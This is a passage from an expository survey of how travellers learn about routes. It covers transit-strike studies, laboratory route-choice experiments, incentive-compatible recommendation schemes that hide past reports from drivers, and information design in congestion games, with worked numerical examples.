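The £380 counts only the London switcher's own forgone benefit, not any benefit to passengers who might have learned from her. The study is therefore evidence of private under-experimentation, in which people explore less than their own interest warrants. In the models of Keller and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, drivers pursue their own interest without error and still explore too little, because most of the benefit goes to others. The strike does not test that claim, but if both problems occur on the roads, the models understate how much drivers under-explore. The private problem should be easier to fix, since a commuter who would gain from trying something new only needs a prompt. Larcom and colleagues suggest that journey-planner apps could supply it.

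An extra passenger also barely slows a train, so a good line stays good when others discover it. Its speed changes little from month to month, so the discovery stays useful. A driver who finds a clear road can't count on it staying clear, because other drivers may crowd it and conditions may change.

Beestermöller and colleagues studied the German train drivers' strikes of October and November 2014. They used four months of bookings from an intercity bus company, covering 33 cities, to compare routes that lost many trains with routes that lost few. Bus sales on the affected routes rose by 32 per cent in the first wave of strikes, mostly to people who had not used the buses before, and stayed 8 per cent higher afterwards. The journal version, *Striking evidence* (2025), reports that the lasting effect was strongest on shorter routes and among leisure travellers.

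The authors also interpret this as under-experimentation, but their model allows two explanations. Passengers may have underrated the buses, or the one-time effort of learning timetables and stops may have put them off. In the second case, a traveller could have been right not to try the bus before the strike and right to stay with it afterwards, because the strike had already forced her to make that effort. Also, intercity buses had been allowed to compete with the railway only since 2013, so it is less surprising that people had not tried them than that Londoners had missed a route on their own network.

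Older strikes had smaller lasting effects. *Analysis and Prediction of Ridership Impacts during Planned Public Transport Disruptions* (2022) cites a review of 13 strikes in which public transport permanently lost between 0.3 and 2.5 per cent of its passengers. Some of those passengers may have found a better way to travel, while others may only have learned that the service could stop. For roads, the same paper cites the collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis in 2007, after which 40 per cent of the affected traffic changed route and 33 per cent changed destination. Drivers can evidently find other routes quickly when they must, but because the bridge was gone, their choices could not show whether they preferred the new routes.

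### Learning routes in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments, unlike strikes, let researchers control what travellers know. In *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023) had 312 students choose between two or three routes, usually for 75 to 110 rounds, with pay that depended on their travel times. After each round, every student saw the times on all the routes, including those they had not taken. The average number of students on each route was close to equilibrium. In one set-up, the equilibrium was 11 students on one road and 5 on the other, and the averages were 10.9 and 5.1.

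Individual choices were less regular. The number of students on each road kept fluctuating from round to round. Students tended to stick with their current route, more so on some routes than others, and they preferred particular routes for reasons that travel times did not explain. No road was hidden from them, so ignorance cannot be the reason. Some of the Londoners who stayed on a slow line may also have done so out of inertia or preference, in which case a better map would not have made them switch.

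Lu, Gao and colleagues included a risky road in another experiment, *The Effect of Real-Time Information on Travelers' Route Choice Behaviors* (2014). Sixteen students at a time drove home on a simulated network for 120 "days". They could take a safe road or a branch that led to a second fork, where they chose between a highway and a detour. One day in four, at random, an incident made the highway very slow, and the students knew these odds. In half of the eight sessions, a sign just before the second fork showed whether there had been an incident.

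Without the sign, 9 of the 16 students should have taken the safe road if everybody minimised expected travel time. On average only 7 did, and trips took 60 minutes instead of the predicted 51.5. These students were willing to take uncertain roads, at least with small stakes. But they were taking a risk with known odds rather than experimenting, because a trip on the highway taught them almost nothing about the next day.

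With the sign, trips averaged 42 minutes, almost exactly as predicted, and 90 per cent of the students took the highway on clear days and the detour on the others. More of them also left the safe road at the first fork, before they could see the sign. They took the uncertain branch partly to get information, much as the optimal policy sends drivers down uncertain roads to learn about them. The students could use the information on the same trip, whereas an experimenter on a real road learns its condition only after enduring any delay.

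## How hiding past reports makes a recommendation worth following

A driver who makes only one trip gets no later benefit from a delay on an uncertain road. The planner could pay her to take it, or could persuade her without money by keeping every past report secret and telling each driver only which road to take. A driver told to take the risky road then can't tell whether nobody has driven it yet and the planner wants to find out what it is like, or somebody drove it an hour ago and found it clear. If the second explanation is likely enough, her best choice is to follow the recommendation.

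### Three drivers, or four

Suppose drivers set out one after another, so that they do not crowd each other. The safe road takes 20 minutes. The risky road takes 10 minutes with probability 0.4 and 40 minutes with probability 0.6, or 28 on average, and its condition stays the same all day. The planner announces that the first driver will take the risky road and that the rest will take it only if it takes her 10 minutes. Every driver understands the scheme but does not know her place in line, and thinks every place equally likely.

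A driver who knew she was first would expect 28 minutes and take the safe road instead. A driver who does not know has to weigh up the ways in which she could have received the recommendation. With N drivers, the planner sends one to the risky road for certain and each of the other N − 1 with probability 0.4, and those others need only 10 minutes. Dividing the total minutes that drivers can expect to spend on the risky road by the number of drivers expected there gives the expected time of a driver who hears "take the risky road":

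(28 + 4(N − 1)) / (1 + 0.4(N − 1)) minutes.

| Drivers in line | Expected minutes after "take the risky road" | Total minutes under the scheme | Total if everyone takes the safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.9 | 44 | 40 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 76 | 80 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 172 | 200 |
| 40 | 11.1 | 652 | 800 |

With three drivers, she is indifferent between following the recommendation and ignoring it, and with four she gains by following it. A recommendation to take the safe road is easier to follow, because the planner makes it only after the first driver has found the risky road bad, so anyone who ignored it would need 40 minutes instead of 20.

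Drivers start to follow the scheme at the same length of line at which it starts to save time. A driver who has no idea of her place in the line expects the average travel time, so she prefers the scheme to the safe road whenever it lowers that average, which is also the planner's goal. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, point out that any group whose members have no idea of their place has no conflict of interest with the planner.

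A planner can hide more experimenters in a longer line of drivers. Each experimenter expects to lose 8 minutes, and each later driver expects to gain 4, from a 0.4 chance of saving 10. A planner who needs several test trips because reports are noisy can therefore hide one experimenter for every two drivers who benefit, or thirteen in a line of forty.

### Why a bare recommendation is enough

The scheme has to meet two obedience constraints:

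- given the recommendation "take the risky road", the risky road's expected time is no more than the safe road's;
- given the recommendation "take the safe road", the risky road's expected time is no less than the safe road's.

Kremer and colleagues prove that only the constraint for the worse-looking road needs checking. Before any recommendation, drivers expect the risky road to take 28 minutes. Their expected times after the two recommendations, weighted by how often each is given, must also average 28. So if drivers expect 20 minutes or less when the risky road is recommended, they must expect 28 or more when the other road is. With four drivers, the risky road is recommended 55 per cent of the time, and drivers then expect it to take 18.2 minutes. The other 45 per cent of the time, they expect it to take 40.

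A planner can achieve as much by recommending a road as by sending richer messages, such as an estimated travel time or a partial list of earlier trips. This follows from the revelation principle, which Kremer and colleagues take from work by the economist Roger Myerson. Any message leads the driver to choose one road or the other, so the planner can send the name of that road instead. The driver then knows less, because several messages have become one. But that road was her best choice after each of those messages, so it is still her best choice when she cannot tell them apart. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, add that the planner must know exactly what drivers believe, since otherwise it cannot work out which road each message would lead to.

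### When drivers know their place in line

If the drivers in the example knew their places in the order, the first would refuse to test the uncertain road. The second would know this and refuse for the same reason, as would every driver after that. Kremer and colleagues show that no scheme can get them to test it. Drivers who know their place will try the less promising road only if the road they favour might turn out slower than the other road's average. Here that average is 28 minutes, and the favoured road always takes 20.

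Their main model therefore makes both roads uncertain. In their example, converted to minutes, the old road takes between 25 and 31 minutes and the new one between 25 and 35, with every value in each range equally likely. Each road takes the same time on every trip. The averages are 28 and 30, so the first driver takes the old road and the planner learns how long it takes.

If the planner published the old road's time, the second driver would try the new road only if the old one had taken more than 30 minutes, which has a one-in-six chance. Otherwise she would take the old road, and so would everyone after her. A planner who keeps the time secret can recommend the new road whenever the old one took more than 29 minutes. A second driver who gets this recommendation knows only that the old road takes between 29 and 31 minutes, or 30 on average. That is no better than the new road, so she is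 willing to try it, and the chance that she does so doubles to one in three.

The planner may tell the third driver to take the new road for either of two reasons. The second driver may have tested it and found it faster, in which case the third gains. Or the old road may have taken a little less than 29 minutes, in which case the planner is using the third driver to test the new road, and she expects to lose time. The planner can widen the range of old-road times for which she is the tester until her expected loss equals her expected gain. Each later driver will accept a slightly larger expected loss, because the planner is more likely to already know which road is faster.

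| Driver | First to try the new road if the old one took | Chance that someone has tried it by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 to 31 minutes | 33% |
| 3 | 27.5 to 29 | 58% |
| 4 | 26.4 to 27.5 | 76% |
| 5 | 25.5 to 26.4 | 91% |
| 6 | 25 to 25.5 | 100% |

These figures differ from those of Kremer and colleagues, who put the third driver's limit at the equivalent of 26.8 minutes and have the fourth driver finish the testing. Their calculation leaves out the even chance that the second driver's test shows the new road to be no faster, but the error does not affect their theorems. They prove that the best scheme always has this form, in which the slowest results on the old road lead to a test first, and that the number of drivers it needs does not grow with the length of the line. The expected losses of all the experimenters after the second driver add up to at most the gap between the two averages,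 2 minutes here, and each of them can bear at least the 0.42 minutes that the third driver can. So the average loss per driver, compared with a planner who could give orders, shrinks towards zero as the line gets longer.

When the line of drivers is short, the planner stops testing the new road earlier. If the old road took 25.1 minutes and five drivers are left, nobody should test the new one.

Drivers usually know roughly, but not exactly, where they come in the order of travel. Kremer and colleagues suppose that each driver knows only whether she is travelling before, during or after the rush hour. The best scheme then asks only the first driver in each of these three blocks to experiment, and it works better when the blocks are larger.

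### Recommending an untested road at a limited rate

In that model, one trip is enough to resolve the uncertainty. Che and Hörner (2015), in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, study a website that recommends new products, such as films, and learns about them gradually. As in the model of Keller and colleagues, only a good product can produce proof of its quality, and proof is likely to come sooner when more people try it. Once the site has proof, it recommends the product to everyone. Before then, it recommends the product to some people anyway, which Che and Hörner call spam. They ask how much spam people will tolerate.

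Their two-period example fits the roads of 20, 10 and 40 minutes. Suppose that a crowd of drivers sets out each hour and that, if the risky road is good, there is an even chance that the planner has heard so before the first crowd leaves. The planner then has proof with probability 0.2. Without proof, the chance that the road is good falls to 0.25, and a driver who takes it expects to lose 12.5 minutes. Let α be the share of drivers whom the planner sends there anyway. They will follow as long as

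0.2 × 10 ≥ 0.8 × α × 12.5,

so α can be at most 0.2. If the planner sent one driver in three, the recommendation would not be credible and nobody would go.

This limit rises with time. Che and Hörner assume that when a fifth of a crowd tries a good road, the planner gets proof with probability one fifth. The planner is therefore more likely to have proof by the second hour, so α can rise to about 0.23, and then to 0.26 in the third hour. They find the same pattern in their full model, where the site spams very little just after a product's release, then more and more, and stops when it has gone so long without proof that the product no longer seems worth testing.

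A planner may not want to use the whole allowance. In the example, the first crowd loses five times as much from testing the road as each later crowd gains, so the planner would want to test it only if more than five later crowds were coming.

Che and Hörner also let people choose when to ask for a recommendation, which gives those who arrive early a reason to wait for others to do the testing. The best policy is for the site to give no information for a period, then send a burst of spam that tapers off slowly enough to make waiting pointless. This policy would be hard to copy in a routing app, since few people can put off the drive to work until somebody else has tested the road.

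### Making a learning algorithm obedient

Real reports are noisy, and a planner may have dozens of routes to learn about. Computer scientists have good algorithms for such problems, but these assume that the algorithm's choice is always followed. Mansour and colleagues found a way to make any such algorithm incentive compatible, even when each driver knows exactly how many drivers went before her.

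The building block is a phase of L drivers. The planner picks one of them at random and sends her on the road that needs testing. The others take whichever road looks fastest from earlier reports. With two roads, everybody obeys if

L ≥ 1 + g / E[max(Y, 0)],

where g is the gap between the roads' average times before any trips, and Y is the time the planner expects the less promising road to save once it has enough reports on the favourite. The denominator measures how much a driver can hope to gain from the planner's knowledge. For the old and new roads above, g is 2 minutes and the denominator is 1/12, so L is 25. The planner sends 25 drivers down the old road, then hides one experimenter among the next 25. Kremer and colleagues' scheme tests the new road by the sixth driver, but they tailored it to this exact problem.

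To convert a whole algorithm, the planner first collects a few reports on every road in this way. Then, in each phase, the algorithm picks the road for one hidden driver and receives only her result. It runs as it would if drivers always obeyed, but L times more slowly. The other drivers do at least as well on average as the hidden driver, because the planner sends them to the road that looks best given all the reports so far.

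Mansour and colleagues measure the loss by regret, the total time lost compared with always taking the best road. If the original algorithm's regret after t trips is R(t), the obedient version's is at most L × R(t/L), where L is the phase length, plus the time lost in the start-up stage. The regret of good algorithms grows like the square root of t, so the obedient version loses up to √L times as much. Their theorem requires longer phases for this conversion, about 65 trips for the old and new roads, so the loss could be eight times as large. It could be far larger if drivers felt more certain that the old road was faster.

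The method can't work if drivers hold certain beliefs. Suppose they think the new road takes as long as the old one plus some extra time that doesn't depend on how slow the old road is. The planner then learns nothing from reports on the old road about which road is faster, so it never has the information it needs to persuade drivers.

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, removed most of the continuing loss from persuading drivers to explore. They studied Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm from 1933 that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the reports so far. They proved that if drivers' beliefs about the different options are independent, Thompson sampling is incentive compatible without modification once the planner has a fixed number of reports on each option. After that, the planner no longer needs phases to hide which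 drivers are exploring, so the loss from persuasion occurs only in the start-up stage and does not grow with the number of trips. If all the options look equally good beforehand, persuasion causes no loss.

The start-up stage can be very long. Sellke and Slivkins show that its length typically grows as a power of the number of options but exponentially with the strength of drivers' beliefs, and that no scheme can avoid this. Their algorithm shortens the wait by letting hidden tests build on one another, much as α rises in Che and Hörner's example. Their result is more hopeful when one road is familiar and the other new, the case that matters most to drivers. With two options, the wait grows exponentially with the strength of beliefs about the option people are less sure about. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023) extends the approach to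 options that share features, such as two routes that cross the same bridge.

### A road that keeps changing

These schemes assume that a road is permanently good or bad. In the two-path model of Li and colleagues, its condition changes, and drivers who can see p refuse some of the optimal policy's choices. They prove that if the planner hides past reports and sends only recommendations, following the optimal policy is an equilibrium. The earlier example, with a delay of 50 minutes on the safe road, shows why.

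The optimal policy uses the risky road whenever a myopic driver would. A driver told to take the safe road can therefore infer that p is below 0.5 and that the risky road would delay her by more than 50 minutes, so she follows the recommendation.

A driver who is told to take the risky road knows only that p is in the range where the policy recommends it. At some values in this range she would rather refuse, but she can't tell which value p has, so she averages over the range. Suppose the planner has been at work so long that the driver's belief about p matches how often it takes each value in the long run. Let λ be the average delay per trip under the optimal policy, over both roads. Starting from the long-run pattern, each trip has an expected delay of λ, so the policy's discounted total is λ/(1 − δ). Sending everybody on the safe road would give a total of 50/(1 − δ), and the optimal policy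 cannot do worse than that, so λ is at most 50. Trips on the safe road have a delay of exactly 50, so trips on the risky road must average 50 or less, and she follows the recommendation.

This extends the reasoning about the line of four drivers to an endless line, and it works only if no car slows another. *Distributed Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (2024) proves that when many drivers share the same roads, the price of anarchy can still be infinite with recommendations alone.

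The optimal policy requires the chances of hazards and changes, which a real planner would not know. Li and colleagues therefore examined Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost of each choice by trial and error. Their version bases its choice on the last K trips, each recorded as a hazard, a clear run or no report, so there are 3 to the power K possible histories. With K = 3, its total cost was already close to the optimum.

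Neither half of the proof applies to a policy that is only nearly optimal, because such a policy might recommend the safe road when the risky one looks better, or do worse on average than the safe road would. Li and colleagues computed both obedience constraints over a fine grid of values for the safe road's cost, the discount factor and the chance that the road keeps its condition. With small K, drivers would disobey at some of these values. The ranges where they would disobey shrank as K grew and became trivial once K reached 6, which gives 729 possible histories. Li and colleagues conjecture that drivers fully obey as K grows without limit, but they tested this only numerically.

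They also added a second uncertain road of the same kind. The best policy no longer follows simple cut-offs, but Q-learning met the obedience constraints at every value they tried, even with K = 1. They state without proof that hiding reports works as before for the optimal policy. The averaging argument rules out a driver switching to the safe road, but not to the other uncertain one. That case needs a separate argument, because the planner may sometimes prefer the road it knows less about to the one that currently looks faster.

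### What drivers have to believe

All these schemes assume that the planner follows the announced rule and that drivers trust it to. But the planner has reasons to break the rule. In the example of the old and new roads, suppose the old road took 26 minutes. Under the scheme, the fifth driver tests the new road, but the planner would rather send the second driver so that three more people could use the result. If the second driver expected this, the recommendation would tell her nothing about the old road. She would then expect 30 minutes on the new road and 28 on the old, and take the old one.

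Kremer and colleagues report that Waze's president and cofounder admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it, and they add that Waze must be careful how often it does this at drivers' expense. But Waze's users have no announced rule to check, and a driver who cannot tell whether the app tests roads on one driver in a thousand or one in three cannot calculate whether a recommendation is worth following, as drivers in the models do.

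A scheme that relies on drivers being unsure of their place in line can fail too. In the first example, the first driver is the experimenter, and a driver follows the recommendation as long as she thinks there is at most a one-third chance that she is first. Someone who sets out at five in the morning after a night of flooding may think the chance is higher. Drivers also gain by finding out their place, for example by asking whether anybody has got through. Kremer and colleagues suggest that a planner worried about this could use the scheme for drivers who know their exact place. Mansour and colleagues note that such a scheme also works for drivers who are unsure. But it cannot get anyone onto the risky road when the safe road's time is certain.

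Drivers may also disagree about p. If the planner and most drivers put it at 0.4, a line of three is long enough. A driver who puts it at 0.3 would follow only in a line of at least five, and one who puts it at 0.1 only in a line of at least eighteen. In a line of forty, anyone who thinks the road has at least a 5 per cent chance of being good will follow. A long line can therefore persuade drivers with quite different beliefs, but the planner needs some idea of how pessimistic they are. In one version of Mansour and colleagues' method, the planner needs to know only which road drivers expect to be faster and rough limits on their beliefs.

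Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, do without a shared prior by using a learning algorithm with low swap regret. Low swap regret means that, whatever the roads do, drivers sent to the risky road would have saved almost no time, averaged over the whole period, by taking the safe one instead, and the same holds in reverse for drivers sent to the safe road. A driver who doesn't know where in the period she falls faces that same average, so she has almost nothing to gain by ignoring the recommendation, whatever she believes about the roads.

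In exchange, Ramalingam and colleagues need drivers to be unsure of their place in line by about 500 places in either direction, while the method of Mansour and colleagues works even on a customer who knows that she is number 113,495. Each driver must also believe that every road has a reasonable chance of being clearly the best and that conditions change slowly. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, in which drivers could still gain a little by disobeying, and the guarantee weakens as drivers think it less likely that a given road is the best. For an app with many users, most of this seems easier to accept than a prior that everybody shares.

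The assumption that each driver makes a single trip is harder to defend. A commuter remembers her own trips and the recommendations she received. If she knows that nobody has driven the risky road since she did, she may be able to work out p, and she will refuse to go when p is 0.45. The difficulty is greatest when the same forty people set out together on the first morning after a flood, because there are no earlier drivers for the planner to hide an experimenter among. Whoever hears "take the risky road" that morning knows she is the experimenter, and she will go only if she expects to gain enough from it on later mornings.

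## How sharing a discovery removes the reason to make it

A good road saves the experimenter less time on later mornings if other drivers learn about it. If nobody else knows, she has it to herself the next day. If the planner tells everyone, 25 other drivers join her, and she saves only about half as much time. This effect is central to *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing*, the January 2020 preprint that the forty-driver example comes from.

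### The same forty drivers, two mornings

In the simplest version of the model, the same forty drivers make the trip twice, say on Monday and Tuesday. The risky road's condition is the same on both mornings, but nobody knows it before Monday's trip. Anyone who takes the road on Monday learns the condition for certain from her own travel time. Each driver wants to minimise her total time over the two trips, counting both equally, so δ is 1.

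Meigs and colleagues assume that a lone driver on the risky road expects a longer trip than the 50 minutes she would spend on the safe road with all forty cars on it. Her expected time on the risky road is 150 − 149.1p minutes, so the assumption holds when p is below about 0.67. Above that, drivers would take the risky road on Monday simply to save time that day. At p = 0.9, three of them would. Below 0.67, the only reward for taking it on Monday is a faster trip on Tuesday.

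Under this assumption, at most one driver experiments. If two drivers took the risky road on Monday, each would need twice as long as a lone driver, and so would expect to spend more than 100 minutes on that trip. Either could instead take the safe road on both mornings and spend at most 100 minutes in total, since it never takes more than 50 minutes a trip. Each would therefore rather leave the risky road to the other. With three or more drivers on the risky road, each would have an even stronger reason to leave it.

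The proof holds whatever the planner tells drivers, because the safe road is always available. But it doesn't determine which of the forty drivers takes the uncertain road. If two drivers each thought they were the volunteer and the road was bad, both would spend five hours on it.

### What Tuesday is worth to her

Compared with staying on a safe road that all forty drivers use, going first costs the experimenter an expected 100 − 149.1p extra minutes on Monday. If the road is good, she saves some number of minutes on Tuesday, which we can call s. If it is bad, she goes back to the safe road and saves nothing. She is willing to go when p × s is at least 100 − 149.1p, which means

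p ≥ 100 / (149.1 + s).

Only s depends on what the planner does with her discovery.

If information is private, nobody else learns what she found. The other 39 drivers still think the road is probably too slow and stay off it, so if it is good, she drives it alone in 0.9 minutes instead of 50. Her saving s is then 49.1 minutes, and she tries the road if p is at least 0.50.

Under full information, everyone knows by Tuesday whether the uncertain road is good. If it is, drivers spread out until 26 cars are on it and 14 are on the safe road, and her trip on it takes 23.4 minutes. Her saving s is then only 26.6 minutes, and she tries the road if p is at least 0.57. If she is among the 14 on the safe road instead, her trip takes 24 minutes, which barely changes the threshold.

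At p = 0.55, for example, going first adds 18 minutes to her drive on Monday. She can expect to save 27 minutes on Tuesday if she alone knows the answer, but only 14.6 if everyone does. So she goes first under private information and stays on the safe road under full information.

Crowding causes the whole difference. Suppose the good road had ten times the capacity, so that each car added only 0.09 minutes to the trip. Under full information all forty drivers would use it on Tuesday, but each would need only 3.6 minutes. The thresholds would be 0.500 and 0.509, and telling everyone about the discovery would do almost no harm. The problem is worst on a road that is fast when empty and fills up quickly, such as a back street that avoids a jam.

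Full information also changes who is better off. At p = 0.6 under private information, the experimenter expects to spend 81 minutes over the two mornings and the other drivers expect to spend 98. When everyone hears her findings, she expects about 95 minutes and the others about 83. Each driver would then rather somebody else experimented, although the one who does still does better than if nobody did.

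### When the group would want somebody to go

The planner counts everyone's time. As before, one driver's test on Monday loses the group 61 driver-minutes if the road is bad and saves it 88.1 if the road is good. On Tuesday, a planner who could give orders would then put 24 cars on the good road, which cuts the total from 2,000 driver-minutes to 934.4, a gain of 1,065.6. Experimenting is therefore worthwhile when

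p × (88.1 + 1,065.6) ≥ (1 − p) × 61,

which means when p is at least 61/1,214.7, or about 0.05.

The planner would accept odds ten times worse than any single driver would. Even if drivers chose for themselves on Tuesday and put 26 cars on the good road instead of 24, the planner's threshold would still be about 0.05. The crowding that deters a driver from experimenting therefore hardly matters to the group, which loses 10 driver-minutes to it out of more than a thousand.

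The thresholds divide p into four ranges.

| Prior p | Social optimum | Private information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Nobody tries the road | Nobody tries it | Nobody tries it |
| 0.05 to 0.50 | One driver tries it | Nobody tries it | Nobody tries it |
| 0.50 to 0.57 | One driver tries it | One driver tries it | Nobody tries it |
| 0.57 to 0.67 | One driver tries it | One driver tries it | One driver tries it |

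Below 0.05 there is no conflict, because the road is so likely to be bad that neither the drivers nor the planner wants it explored.

The range from 0.05 to 0.50 is by far the widest. At p = 0.3, a test would save the group about 303 driver-minutes on average, even after counting the experimenter's own loss. But she would expect to drive for about 141 minutes over the two mornings, compared with 100 if nobody tested the road, even if she had the road to herself on Tuesday when it turned out to be good. A planner who wanted her to test it would have to add to her reward, for example with money.

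When p is between 0.50 and 0.57, the experimenter tries the uncertain road only if she can keep the discovery to herself, and then hardly anybody benefits from it. Above 0.57, she tries the road either way, so the planner should tell everyone what she finds. The next table gives the expected total for all forty drivers over both mornings at one value of p in each range.

| Driver-minutes over two mornings | p = 0.55 | p = 0.60 |
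|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries the road | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Private information | 3,931 | 3,919 |
| Full information | 4,000 | 3,338 |
| Social optimum | 3,393 | 3,332 |

At p = 0.60, full information comes within 6 driver-minutes of the optimum. At p = 0.55 it saves nothing, because no one tests the uncertain road and there is no discovery to share. With private information, someone does test the road at p = 0.55, but the group saves only 69 of a possible 607 driver-minutes, because 39 drivers take the safe road on Tuesday without knowing that a much faster one is open.

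A planner can also tell only some drivers about the discovery. Each additional car on the good road adds 0.9 minutes to the experimenter's trip on Tuesday, so the planner can let in as many cars as the experimenter will accept and still be willing to experiment. Meigs and colleagues show that, for this reason, the best scheme shares the news only partially.

### When the planner already knows the road

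Full information also causes a milder problem, even when there is nothing left to discover. If a road camera had shown the planner on Monday that the road was good, telling everyone would have put 26 cars on it instead of 24 and wasted 10 driver-minutes.

The planner can easily fix this. When the risky road is good, the planner can send 24 randomly chosen drivers to it and tell the other 16 to take the safe road. Those 16 would save 3.5 minutes by switching, but they don't know that, because the planner would also tell them to take the safe road if the risky one were bad. Switching would then add 100 minutes to their trip. They follow the recommendation as long as p is below about 0.99.

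Correcting the division of traffic adds little to the incentive to explore. If the experimenter knows that 24 cars instead of 26 will be on the good road on Tuesday, she saves another 1.8 minutes, and the threshold at which she explores falls only from 0.569 to 0.563. To persuade her to explore at p = 0.55, the planner would have to keep traffic on the good road well below the most efficient level.

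Information design is economists' term for choosing what to tell whom. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025; first presented in 2017) applied it to roads in uncertain condition and showed that choosing suitable information to share can reduce congestion. Most work since 2017 assumes a planner who already knows every road's condition, so it concerns only how to divide the traffic.

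Telling everyone the truth can be worse than telling them nothing. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* (Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim, 2015) describes a thousand drivers choosing between two roads. A clear road takes an hour if all thousand use it and proportionally less if fewer do. A road with an accident takes an hour however many cars are on it. Suppose exactly one road has had an accident. If drivers don't know which one, they split evenly, so half need an hour and half need 30 minutes, for an average of 45. If they do know, they all take the clear road and each needs an hour.

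If an app tells everyone which road is clear, all thousand drivers choose it, and the trip takes an hour there too. With a one-in-five chance of an accident on each road, the average trip is 36 minutes without the app and about 41 with it. An even split is the social optimum in every case, so the app does best by sending each driver to a road at random.

### Recommendations when each road has some traffic

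Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, explain why publishing true road conditions may not help. In their model, a road's condition adds a delay that doesn't depend on traffic, and each extra car slows either road by the same amount. Suppose forty drivers choose between a safe road, which takes 20 minutes plus 1 per car, and a risky road. The risky road takes 1 minute per car on good days and 40 minutes plus 1 per car on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally likely.

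| What drivers know | Cars on safe / second road, bad day | Cars on safe / second road, good day | Average total, driver-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the day | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 1,600 |
| The road's condition | 30 / 10 | 10 / 30 | 1,600 |
| Social optimum | 25 / 15 | 15 / 25 | 1,550 |

Five cars should switch from one road to the other in response to the news, but ten do when drivers choose for themselves. This overreaction cancels out the whole benefit of knowing. On a bad day, informed drivers all take 50 minutes, while uninformed drivers take 40 or 60, which also averages 50.

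Tavafoghi and Teneketzis prove that in this model no public message, such as a road sign or radio bulletin, changes the expected total travel time, even if it is exact. Vague and deliberately noisy messages make no difference either. The result depends on travel times rising linearly with traffic, on the delay being separate from the crowding, and on drivers using both roads whatever they hear. With curved travel times, the best public message may be full information, none, or something in between. In the forty-driver example, nobody takes the flooded road without news, so the result doesn't apply, and full information saves over a thousand driver-minutes on a good day.

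Private recommendations can do better than any public message. On a bad day the planner sends 25 randomly chosen drivers to the safe road, and on a good day 15. A driver who hears "take the safe road" concludes that the day is bad with probability 25/40. She expects about 41 minutes on the safe road and 44 on the second road, so she follows the recommendation. A driver who hears "take the second road" expects about 36 minutes there and 39 on the safe road, so she follows it too, and the planner achieves the optimum.

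This works because the two roads are equally good on average. If one is worse on average, the planner needs enough private knowledge to make up for drivers' reluctance to take it. For forty drivers and one minute per car, the condition that Tavafoghi and Teneketzis prove is

σ² ≥ 80D − D²,

where D is the average gap between the roads in minutes, before any traffic, and σ is the standard deviation of the uncertain road's delay. In the example, σ is 20 minutes, so the planner can still reach the optimum if the gap is no more than about 5 minutes. With a 10-minute gap, σ would have to be at least 26. So a planner has more influence over drivers when road conditions vary more.

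Adding a third road can break the scheme even if all the roads are equally good on average. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, show exactly when this happens for a broad class of networks and give an example. Suppose bad weather adds 10 minutes to road A and 15 to road B, good weather takes off the same amounts, and road C never changes. At the social optimum, road A carries slightly more traffic in good weather. A driver sent to road A can therefore infer that the weather is probably good and that road B is probably faster, so she takes B instead. The scheme would work if the weather affected roads A and B equally.

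The planner can also fail with two roads if their condition changes how crowding affects travel times. In an example from Vasserman and colleagues, one road always takes 30 minutes and the other takes an hour if everybody uses it and proportionally less if fewer do, but drivers don't know which is which. The optimum puts a quarter of them on the second road, where they need 15 minutes. A driver who received a recommendation under that scheme would know it had a three in four chance of being for the slow road. She would expect a trip of about 26 minutes if she followed it and 19 if she took the other road. Drivers will accept only an even split, in which everybody needs 30 minutes and the total travel time is 8/7 of the optimum.

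Vasserman and colleagues prove that, with recommendations, total travel time is at worst 8/7 of the optimum for two roads that look alike beforehand, when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Under full information, the limit is 4/3. With m such roads, the limit under recommendations is 4m/(3m + 1), which is 1.29 for ten roads and approaches 4/3 as m grows. When travel times can rise in any way, recommendations keep the total within m times the optimum, while the total under full information has no limit if drivers choose selfishly.

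All these calculations assume that drivers and the planner agree on the odds. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) study how far beliefs can differ before drivers stop obeying. In the example with 25 and 15 cars, drivers follow both recommendations if they think the chance of a bad day is between about 37 and 63 per cent. A planner who wants drivers to obey over a wider range of beliefs must give up some of the time saved, and Hu and Ferguson study how this loss grows.

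### News that harms the people who get it

In the example with the two variable days, full information left drivers no worse off than before. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2018) studies a different kind of information, where some drivers learn of roads they had not known existed. Those drivers can end up worse off.

In the classic example, forty drivers choose between two routes. One starts on a narrow street that takes one minute for each car on it, then continues on a wide road that takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The other has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. Twenty drivers take each route, and each needs 65 minutes. Then an app shows everyone a shortcut that takes no time and connects the end of the first narrow street to the start of the second. All forty drivers now use both narrow streets, because even with forty cars on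 it a narrow street takes 40 minutes and a wide road takes 45. Each driver needs 80 minutes, and anyone who goes back to her old route alone needs 85.

People may learn to react less strongly to news. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, a laboratory experiment, informing everyone made outcomes worse at first. As participants adjusted, groups in which some or all members had information did better than groups in which no one did.

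A planner may even want to share full information because doing so discourages exploring. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis also simulate the same drivers travelling on two successive days, with a planner that already knows the risky road's condition. Drivers who take that road on the first day see its condition for themselves, so they are harder to steer on the second. In some of the simulated cases, the best policy is to reveal the condition to everyone on the second day, because drivers who will be told it then have no reason to explore on the first.

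## The best recommendations for two trips, and where payment is needed

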